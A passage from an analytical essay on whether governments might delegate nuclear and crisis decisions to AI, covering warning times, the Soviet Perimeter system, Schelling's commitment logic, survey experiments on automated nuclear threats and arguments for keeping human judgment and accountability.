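An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and one fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan could arrive in only a few. If crews need five minutes to detect a launch and rule out a fault, and another ten to pass on an order and fire, a 30-minute flight leaves the leader 15 minutes to decide. With a 12-minute flight, the order would have to go out after two minutes, before the crews had finished checking the alarm.

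This deadline applies only to a government that wants to fire after its sensors report an attack but before the missiles land, a policy called launch on warning. The policy's main purpose is to use missiles in fixed silos before the enemy can destroy them.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that if AI speeds up conventional war, governments may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

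The shortage of time is also an argument for automating only the warning. Horowitz points out that quicker detection could give the leader more time. In the invented example, software that cut the crews' five minutes to one would leave the leader 19 minutes of the long flight. It would leave only one minute of the short flight, so faster warning wouldn't always leave enough time to decide. A government facing the short flight would have to delegate the choice or plan to wait until the missiles had landed.

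### More reports than a staff can read

Armed forces keep adding sensors, and each new generation produces more detailed data. American analysts already receive far more data than they could examine unaided.

Chinese officers also complain of having too much data. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Of these, 132 discussed military uses of AI. Forty recommended it for decision-making and ten for understanding the battlefield. Several of those ten presented AI as the solution to having too much data.

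Procurement is better evidence of what an army wants than newspaper articles. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. In some, the PLA asked for software to predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. In at least one, it asked for help for commanders planning responses to "major international and domestic events", which is close to what a government needs in a crisis. However, most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting. The requests also don't show whether anyone delivered a working product.

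Too much data is a good reason to let machines collect and interpret it, but it doesn't follow that they should choose what to do. In practice, interpreting and choosing are harder to separate, because staff who can't read the underlying reports can't easily check the machine's summary, so whoever chooses has to trust it. The overload may also return, because software that can read more data makes it worthwhile to buy more sensors.

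### Fear of a faster rival

Military writers on both sides of the Pacific use an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes this "OODA loop" faster can act before its opponent has understood the previous move.

Competition can make speed look essential even when neither side gains from it. Suppose two fleets each need ten minutes to answer a hostile move, and one cuts its time to two. The slower fleet will often respond too late. If it makes the same cut, neither fleet has an advantage, and both have eight fewer minutes to notice a mistake.

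The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 reflects this competitive pressure. It launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The project covers everything from collecting information to carrying out an attack, although "decision support" implies that a person still chooses.

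Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He mainly meant the speed of adopting AI, not of deciding in a crisis. He ordered officials to arrange for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

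Fast adoption can still affect who decides. Thirty days is a short time to learn how often a new model gives bad military advice, although a newer model may well do so less often. The strategy also requires each of the seven projects to report how long its operations take, and a manager judged on that figure has a reason to shorten the slowest step.

Once software does the preparation, the human decision is likely to be the slowest step. In the Air Force's second experiment, people took about 16 minutes to draft options and software took about eight seconds. If a commander then needs five minutes to choose, choosing takes about a quarter of the total time with a human staff and 97 per cent with the software.

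Chinese officers make the argument for speed more openly. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. In one, Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent combat systems could shorten the OODA loop and make "instant kills" possible. Two authors from an air defence brigade went further and imagined software that would take a list of targets, compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the attack on its own.

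Some writers Takagi read expected AI to help commanders at first, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions in battle. Some thought only another AI could defeat an AI at that last stage. If they are right, an army that keeps people involved in battle decisions will lose to one that leaves those decisions to AI.

Other Chinese authors reject that conclusion. An article in *PLA Daily* on New Year's Eve 2024 said that AI must remain a tool guided by human judgement, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Researchers also differ on how seriously the PLA takes the dangers. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation, whereas Takagi found warnings that military operations could outpace political leaders and send a crisis out of control. Their findings probably differ because Takagi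 surveyed a newspaper's theory pages, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on academic journals, where an engineer writing about target recognition has little reason to discuss escalation. Neither survey shows how much Chinese commanders would delegate in practice.

Speed also matters more in a battle than in a crisis. A crew that fires second may lose its ship, but two governments that both want to avoid war don't necessarily gain by responding to each other sooner. A faster decision would help the prime minister at the reef only if it could prevent something the other side was about to do.

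### Leaders who may be killed or cut off

An enemy may try to win a war by killing the other side's leaders or cutting their communications, which strategists call decapitation. The United States opened its 2003 invasion of Iraq with an air strike intended to kill Saddam Hussein. If only one person can order nuclear retaliation, an enemy might escape it by killing that person. Leaders who fear this have a reason to arrange a response that doesn't depend on their survival.

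A conventional attack can raise the same fear, because some radars and radios serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and warns that such attacks could provoke nuclear retaliation. An Indian air marshal denied speculation that India had hit the Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear site, but a Pakistani commander under fire would have had to guess what India was targeting.

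The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, a partly automated system, to allow retaliation even if an attack killed or cut off its leaders. According to most of the accounts Horowitz cites, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to reach the General Staff. If nobody replied, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets to transmit the order. A machine would therefore have determined whether the country's leaders could still respond. Accounts differ on how the system worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

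Other governments have delegated to people instead. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. A captain can spend days listening for signs that Britain still exists before opening the letter. The fear that an attack will kill leaders or cut them off is therefore a strong reason to delegate, but not necessarily to a machine.

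Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on generals. This motive is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and don't claim that any government has acted on it.

Horowitz doubts that even a government afraid of a decapitation strike would fully automate its early warning. Armed forces want their systems to work, they know that algorithms can fail or be hacked, and they like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons.

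### Smaller staffs

Staff cuts work more slowly than the other pressures and begin in peacetime. When software does a job well, the organisation stops paying people to do it, and after a few years nobody is left who could take the job back. Horowitz worries that countries that completely trusted AI to detect missile launches might reduce the number of officers on watch, leaving no one like Petrov to question the next false alarm.

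With Maven, about 20 people at one headquarters matched the work of a staff of more than 2,000. If those 20 had to work by hand at the old staff's pace, they could do only about 1 per cent of it. They might suspect that a recommendation was wrong but have no practical way to replace it.

There is little evidence that cuts like this have pushed leaders to delegate crisis decisions, and no nuclear power is known to have shrunk its warning crews because it trusted an algorithm. For the PLA, the quality of its officers seems to matter more than their number. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA views decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This could lead to heavy reliance, since an officer who needs the software because of poor judgement isn't well placed to overrule it.

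### When delegating costs less

A simple model shows how these pressures can justify delegating one decision and not another. Let *q* be the chance that a person decides too late and *D* the cost of being late. Let *h* be the chance that a person who decides in time chooses wrongly, and *L* the cost of a wrong response. The average cost of keeping a person is then:

*qD* + (1 − *q*)*hL*

A machine always acts in time but chooses wrongly with probability *m*, so the average loss from delegating is *mL*. Suppose *q* is 30 per cent, *h* is 1 per cent and *m* is 3 per cent, which makes the machine three times as error-prone as the person. These probabilities and the losses below are invented.

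| | Missile interception | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being late (*D*) | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of a wrong response (*L*) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Keeping a person | 30 + 0.7 = 30.7 | 15 + 70 = 85 |
| Delegating | 3 | 300 |
| Cheaper choice | Delegate | Keep the person |

In the interception case, nearly all the harm from having a person decide comes from acting too late. Delegating would remain less harmful until the machine was wrong 30.7 per cent of the time. This helps explain why navies automated missile defence decades ago, when their computers were crude.

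In the nuclear case, nearly all the harm comes from wrong responses. Lateness does little harm because the example assumes that much of the country's force would survive an attack and could retaliate later. The harm from lateness is also averaged over all alarms, including false ones, where a late response does no harm.

In the model, shorter warning and faster rivals raise *q*, the fear of decapitation raises both *q* and *D*, and too many reports or too few staff may raise *h*. Better software lowers *m*. In the nuclear case, delegating becomes the better option once *m* falls below 0.85 per cent, because 0.85 per cent of 10,000 is 85. A government that trusted these figures would therefore hand nuclear retaliation to a machine as soon as its engineers reported an error rate of, for example, 0.5 per cent.

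But nobody can measure *m* for events that haven't happened. Engineers would need to see a machine handle about 350 real alarms in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 0.85 per cent. Only a handful of serious alarms have occurred, all of them false. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks. They could test it on thousands more, but this would measure its error rate only on attacks that somebody had thought to simulate.

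The human error rate is just as uncertain. If *h* were 5 per cent instead of 1, keeping a person would lead to a loss of 365 in the nuclear case, and delegating would lead to a smaller one, even with a machine that was wrong 3 per cent of the time. The officers of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all reached the right answer, but three episodes are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 5. The model shows which quantities matter, but nobody has the figures needed to justify an automatic launch with it.

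### Are crises too fast for people?

The Cuban missile crisis, the best-known nuclear crisis, lasted nearly two weeks, more than 600 times as long as an intercontinental missile's flight. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, and Khrushchev agreed to remove them on 28 October. Kennedy announced a blockade after six days of secret talks, which gave Khrushchev several more days to turn his ships around and negotiate.

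Kennedy also had time to depart from a plan. His advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane, the air force would bomb the site responsible. On 27 October a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy did not order the strike, and the crisis ended the next day. Soviet officers on the island had fired without Moscow's approval, so bombing the site would have retaliated for a decision that Khrushchev hadn't made. Software authorized in advance to carry out the plan would have bombed the site.

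Some decisions in the same crisis had to be made much faster. Also on 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine that was out of contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, until a fellow officer talked him out of it. So a crisis that lasts for weeks can still include moments when someone has only minutes to decide. Some of those moments are too fast for people, even though most crises as a whole are not.

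A modern government might not get six days to deliberate in private, as Kennedy's did during the Cuban missile crisis, because commercial satellites could reveal the missiles to everyone and the public might demand an immediate response. But slow communication was also a danger in 1962. A private letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Faster machines can help leaders in the same way, by reducing the time they spend waiting without reducing their time to think.

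AI may not speed up deliberation much. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) presented a group of experts with a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table, so the assistant gave them another source of advice to question.

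An adversary's use of AI could cause further delay. Chivvis and Kavanagh considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. American officials would need time to check whether it was real, while the public might already be demanding action. The experts also struggled to interpret China's moves when they didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen them.

Chivvis and Kavanagh say that delay could leave the United States always reacting to China, but could also give officials time to consider more options and question their assumptions. They warn that leaders who trust the AI system too much might all accept its assessment, which would shorten the discussion.

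This was one workshop with a hypothetical assistant, so it can't show how much time a real one would add or save. Some of the delay would probably disappear once officials had used a system for years and knew its faults. The finding is compatible with the Air Force's much faster results, because those experiments measured how quickly software produced plans, while the workshop's experts spent their time deciding whether to believe one. A captain who will have only seconds to act has to decide whether to trust the software before the ships leave port.

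### Forces that can wait

Whether a government must respond to a nuclear alarm within minutes depends partly on which of its weapons would survive an attack. A government with missiles hidden on submarines at sea can wait for the explosions, find out who caused them and then retaliate, an ability called second-strike capability. A government whose missiles all sit in known silos may believe it must launch them before they are destroyed.

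In the model, surviving forces keep *D*, the loss from being late, low. At the original figure of 50, the leader should deliberately wait rather than rush a person or delegate. A person who decides in time has a 1 per cent chance of an error that loses 10,000, so the average loss is 100, compared with only 50 for being late. If *D* were 2,000 because few weapons would survive, the average loss would be 2,000 from waiting, 670 from keeping a person and still 300 from delegating. The case for the machine would then be strong even though the machine was no better than before. Delegating has a lower average loss than keeping a person once *D* exceeds about 767.

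Horowitz reaches the same conclusion without calculations. He expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. He presents this as a prediction, since there is little evidence yet about how nuclear states will use modern AI.

AI could also weaken that confidence. Drones and better image recognition might help an enemy follow mobile launchers, and sensor networks might detect submarines in narrow waters. Horowitz is sceptical that this would make a disarming attack practical soon. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate. But a government that merely believed its submarines were vulnerable would still feel pressure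 to act quickly.

Kimball urges nuclear states to move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. That would give leaders more time to decide, even without better software. The usual objection is that an enemy might be more willing to attack silos if it expected the missiles to stay in them. This objection has some merit for a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos, but much less for one with enough submarines at sea to retaliate after losing every silo.

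A government that wants time to think has to protect its leaders, their successors and their communications as well as its missiles. The Soviet Union had missiles on submarines and mobile launchers but still built Perimeter, because it feared that nobody would be left to order a launch.

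## Could a leader gain by giving up the decision on purpose?

The Soviet leadership wanted Perimeter in case an attack killed them. A leader in no such danger might still want a similar machine, because an enemy may find a threat easier to believe if a machine, rather than a person, would carry it out.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a government can gain by giving up control. A government that uses nuclear weapons against another nuclear power will probably be destroyed in return, so it has good reason not to carry out a nuclear threat, and its enemy knows this. The threat becomes believable if the government can no longer hold back, or if events might drag both sides into a war that neither chose. Schelling called the second kind of threat a "threat that leaves something to chance".

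### The game of chicken

The standard illustration is a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can't swerve, so the other driver has to, provided he saw it happen.

Suppose both governments at the reef have nuclear weapons, and each can give way or stand firm. The payoffs below are invented, and the prime minister's comes first in each pair.

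| | Rival gives way | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister gives way | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Prime minister stands firm | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the rival stands firm, the prime minister should give way, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. The rival knows this, so he has little reason to believe her when she says she will fight. But suppose she hands the choice to a machine that will fire unless he withdraws, and he watches her do it. Now he has to choose between losing 1 and losing 100, so he gives way and she gains 1.

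The threat can work even if the machine might not fire. An opponent who stands firm gains 1 if the machine does nothing and loses 100 if it fires. If the chance of firing is 2 per cent, his average result is about −1, which is no better than giving way.

Once the machine is on, the leader loses 100 if it fires for any reason, whether the rival didn't believe her or a sensor failed. If those chances add up to more than about 2 per cent, the same limit as before, she would have done better to give way at the start.

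Automation also adds the most credibility to the threats that are most dangerous to carry out. Nobody doubts that a captain will shoot down an incoming missile, so automating the ship's defences makes that threat no more believable. Automation makes a threat more credible only if a person would probably not carry it out, and people usually hold back because the result would be catastrophic.

### How Perimeter worked

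Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the closest any government has come to building such a machine. The best public account is by Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, uses the name only for the rockets that carried the launch order, while Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, use it for the whole arrangement. Together they give this sequence:

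1. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the top political and military leaders would confer on a secure line and could send a "preliminary command". This opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions were met.
2. Sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory by measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
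3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had contact with the leadership. If it did, the leaders decided what to do, and they could choose not to respond.
4. If contact was lost, authority to launch passed to an officer in a protected bunker.
5. If the order came, rockets would take off and transmit it directly to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

So a person still stood between the machine's finding and a launch, but we don't know how much freedom that person had. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the historian David Hoffman calls the bunker's officers a "human firewall". He says some people expected them to deliberate, while others thought soldiers drilled to obey would launch without hesitating.

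Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic version also existed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises what several of them told a Pentagon contractor. Colonel General Danilevich said the Soviet Union explored an automatic trigger but stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Others said the military deployed one, to be switched on only in a crisis.

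A document from 1985 supports Danilevich's account. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces the complaint and concludes that nobody ever built the system. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained that the proposal was neglected if his own department had already delivered the system.

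Perimeter was also nearly the opposite of what Schelling's argument requires. Moscow kept it secret, and it became publicly known abroad only in the 1990s. According to Hoffman, its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, not to deter the United States. A leader who trusted the bunker could answer an alarm with the preliminary command and then wait to see whether anything exploded. The appeal of this is easy to see in a Soviet general's account of a 1972 exercise, in which Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

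Russia probably still has Perimeter in some form. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said the system was working and had been improved. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", as The Moscow Times (2020) reported. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably survived, though some details may have changed. These sources don't establish whether an officer in a bunker still makes the final decision.

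### The Estonia experiments

No government has openly made an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys to study how people might react to one. They chose a threat made by an aggressor because it is a hard case. Some political scientists, such as Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, argue that nuclear weapons are of little use beyond self-defence, because nobody believes a government would use them to take territory.

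British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin had publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch the attack automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second added that the AI system was on.

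Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In the two public samples, each person read one version. The members of parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
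| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervened | Up 12.3 points | Up | No change, about 39% for both versions |
| Support for intervening | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, 20 per cent strongly opposed intervening against the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent against the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported intervening despite the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to increase public support for military spending and for keeping Britain's own nuclear weapons. It did neither, perhaps because the ordinary threat had already alarmed people so much.

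Oddly, the MPs became less willing to intervene without thinking nuclear use any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one, or thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The study's design could also explain the result, because an MP who reads both versions can see what the researchers are comparing and may feel that the answers ought to differ. The effect is also small, since 9 points is about ten MPs.

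The wording may explain some of the public's reaction. Putin's threat concerned the use of missiles or aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but the machine would fire if it merely detected a missile launch or a deployment of aircraft. People could reasonably expect this looser trigger to be met more often, whether a person or a machine was in charge. A better test would give Putin and the computer the same trigger.

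Even taken at face value, the results suggest that automating the threat would leave a leader worse off. Suppose that, with the payoffs from the reef example, a rival defies an ordinary threat half the time, and that automation reduces this by 9 percentage points, to 41 per cent. A leader who makes an ordinary threat and gives way when defied is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, for an average of zero. A leader who has automated the threat gains 1 in 59 per cent of cases and loses 100 in the other 41 per cent, which end in nuclear war, for an average of about −40.

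### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin want an automated system for a different purpose, to ensure the United States could answer a surprise attack at all. They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave a president with six minutes at most. Under their proposal, the president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, decide which approved response fitted it, and give the order.

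They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. As alternatives, they suggest that the United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is imminent, or put fast weapons close to its rivals in the hope of pushing them into arms control. They care less about which option the country picks than about getting it to stop ignoring the shrinking time to respond.

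A month later, O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin in *Whither Skynet?* that the time leaders have to respond to an attack had not shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower on a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten a port but not the headquarters in Nebraska that directs American nuclear forces. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope in a crisis with an enemy that was feeding it false data and destroying its sensors. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but O'Brien pointed out that a Go player can always see where the pieces are.

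His alternatives are cheap and ordinary: mobile command posts, spare communications, sealed letters on submarines, as Britain uses, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. They would solve most of the problem that Lowther and McGiffin describe, because a response must be certain if it is to deter a first strike, but it matters much less whether it comes within six minutes.

Two former American officials reached a similar view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, said that removing the human would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. He thinks Russia has an automated system because it doesn't trust its people to carry out an order, whereas American commanders are confident that theirs would. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the White House, said that a government could have fed its war plan to a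 computer long ago, without any AI. But McGuire also doubts that large submarines can count on staying hidden for even another five to ten years. If they can't, a delayed response would be less certain, which helps the case for giving up the decision.

### What the rival has to know and believe

A commitment can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. Belyakov wrote that the Soviet Union should activate his automatic system "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig reads the notification as a way to discourage an attack on the leadership. Top Soviet leaders did not support the idea, and the Soviet Union did not try to explain its actual procedures to the United States.

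The rival must also believe that nobody will switch the machine off. This is harder to show than a steering wheel thrown from a car window, because nobody can see that a program lacks an off switch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers how a government might prove it. Showing the rival the source code would reveal the program's weaknesses. Demonstrations, public statements and leaked or intercepted messages could help, but a government could fake all of them. The surveys avoided this difficulty by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed everything.

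A leader would be tempted to keep a secret off switch in order to stop a mistake. If the rival suspected the switch existed, that would weaken the threat, but perhaps only slightly. For their second and third studies, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible than the ordinary one.

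If a rule is precise enough for software, the rival can also see what it leaves out. In the Estonian scenario the triggers are missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could send tanks and artillery instead. Putin could decide that tanks counted too, but a program would respond to them only if someone had included them in the rule. A broader rule would close the gap but cause more false alarms.

### False alarms and double commitments

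A person who threatens nuclear war can still hesitate when the screens show an attack, as officers did in 1979, 1980 and 1983. A leader who automates the threat deliberately removes that hesitation, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) explains that a launch prompted by a false warning is especially hard to catch. A command system can detect an unauthorised launch because the events look abnormal, but a false warning sets off the same sequence of events as a real attack.

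The risk also builds up while the machine is on. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each day, the chance of a mistaken launch would reach 2 per cent after 20 days. At the reef, that would cancel out the whole advantage over giving way at the start, even if the rival backed down on the last day. Fear of an accident might make the rival back down sooner, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that this fear could help the side making the threat, but that side would run the same risk of destruction.

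In a game of chicken, whoever commits first wins, so both leaders have a reason to hurry. Suppose each sets a machine to fire unless the other's fleet leaves the reef by noon, and each announces this before hearing the other's announcement. Without the machines, either leader could have ended the danger by withdrawing, but now they must arrange for both fleets to leave by noon. If the prime minister withdraws and her rival's fleet stays, her own machine will fire at it.

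### Automating or only claiming to

Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate a nuclear launch, because leaders dislike giving up personal control over important decisions. The two expect the temptation to be strongest for a government that is losing a conventional war, fears for its leaders' lives or distrusts its own generals. The Soviet Union feared for its leaders' lives more than most governments did and considered a proposal for full automation, but the best evidence is that it still kept officers in the bunker to control the launch.

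Bluffing looks more attractive, because a leader who only pretends to have automated the launch can still give way if the rival calls the bluff. It might often work. With the payoffs at the reef, a rival who thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the claim was true should back down, because a chance of war of about 2 per cent is enough to make that the better choice. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that rivals who catch a leader lying will be more suspicious of later claims. Rivals may well be suspicious of the first claim too, since everyone can see the incentive to bluff.

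Schwartz and Horowitz want the nuclear powers to ban automated launch in a binding treaty, which would go further than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. That is a serious weakness if a government wants a secret system for retaliation. It matters less for coercion, because a government that wants to frighten its rivals with such a system has to announce it, and would therefore be declaring, truthfully or not, that it had broken the treaty.

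## Why might leaders keep the final decision?

Most leaders would probably refuse to automate a nuclear launch because they like to be in charge, as Schwartz and Horowitz expect. Leaders also have less selfish reasons to keep the final decision. People may be better than machines at judging what is worth fighting over, a country needs someone to answer for a war, and many crises end in a bargain that a leader has to make and keep.

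### Judgment about aims

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that AI will make human judgment in war more valuable, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. The best-known version of the argument is *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021). Goldfarb and Lindsay use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as whether the object at 03:40 was a missile or whether the other side will fire again. They use "judgment" to mean deciding how much each outcome is worth. A prime minister needs more judgment when a machine makes ten forecasts instead of one, because there are then ten outcomes to weigh.

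Sometimes a person can make a judgment in advance and write it down. If a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, a developer can build that treatment into the software and leave the doctor little to decide. But patients with diabetes need different treatments from one another, so their doctor still has to choose. Similarly, a captain can set rules in advance for shooting down missiles, but a government can't do that for a dispute whose stakes change from day to day.

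Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon hits the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

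Leaders are likely to keep the final decision on whether to bomb a coastal battery in a dispute over a reef, because a machine would have few comparable crises to learn from and the cabinet may disagree about what the reef is worth.

This argument assumes that AI predicts without understanding why a prediction matters, but today's language models can discuss aims at length. If the prime minister asked one how much the risk of a wider war should count against silencing the battery, it could suggest a figure based on the country's treaties, her speeches and the likely deaths. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the model would be predicting her judgment. If it did this well, machines could supply judgment as well as prediction, and the comparison with butter would no longer hold.

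For now, such figures are unreliable. In Elbaum and Panter's game, the weight a small model gave to peace depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. Newer models may be more consistent. A harder problem is that leaders often don't know what they want when a crisis begins. Kennedy and his advisers started by discussing air strikes on Cuba, but he ended up trading away missiles in Turkey. A model that had studied everything Kennedy said on the first day might have correctly predicted what he wanted that day and recommended an air strike.

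Even if a model reasoned about aims better than any cabinet, that would not settle whose aims should count. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, describes the highest form of judgment in national security as deciding "what is worth killing and dying for", and holds that AI cannot make such judgments. "Cannot" is too strong, since a model will readily produce an answer, but the people whose lives would be at stake elected the prime minister and have not given a software company the right to decide for them.

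The argument from judgment also supports keeping people in war generally more than it supports keeping the decision with the head of government. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect authority to move to the top where someone can write the judgment down in advance, because machines will carry out the commander's wishes faithfully. Where no one can, they expect authority to spread downwards, because somebody must judge what each new prediction means and even junior staff will have to consider the politics. They also warn that an enemy who cannot beat the machines will attack the human judgment behind them, for example by spreading disinformation or dividing allies.

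### Someone to answer for a war

Constitutions name the people who may order or approve a war, such as the president and Congress in the United States. International law allows force in self-defence only if it is necessary and proportionate, so someone must be able to argue that it was. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, only a person in a position to control or direct a state's actions can commit the crime of aggression. These rules all assume a human decision-maker, whom others can question, vote out or put on trial.

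Leaders have personal reasons to keep the final decision. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, expects that those who followed a machine's advice into a failed war would find the war harder to defend and could face anything from censure to removal from office. Sarah Logan, whose work Erskine and Miller describe, points out that governments normally leave records of how they decided to fight, such as the minutes of meetings, which investigators use to hold people to account. If a model's output replaced part of the discussion, the minutes might record what the model recommended but not why. Logan proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can assign responsibility without complete records.

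However, a leader may want a machine to blame. Erskine and Miller worry that as AI seems more human, people will treat it as able to bear responsibility, and so let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". Lushenko cites research suggesting that people tend to blame the machine when a human-machine team makes a mistake. Blaming bad advice has worked before. In 2003 the American and British governments went to war over Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist, and blamed much of the error on faulty intelligence. George W. Bush was re-elected in 2004 and Tony Blair in 2005, though Blair had a much smaller majority.

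But Bush and Blair had both made the decision themselves, and could say that it was reasonable given what they had been told. A leader who had let software start the war would have to explain why he or she had switched it on. So a leader who wants someone else to share the blame would do better to approve a war that a machine has recommended. The need for someone to answer for a war therefore gives leaders a strong reason to keep formal authority, but much less reason to keep effective control.

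### Leaders who want to stay in power

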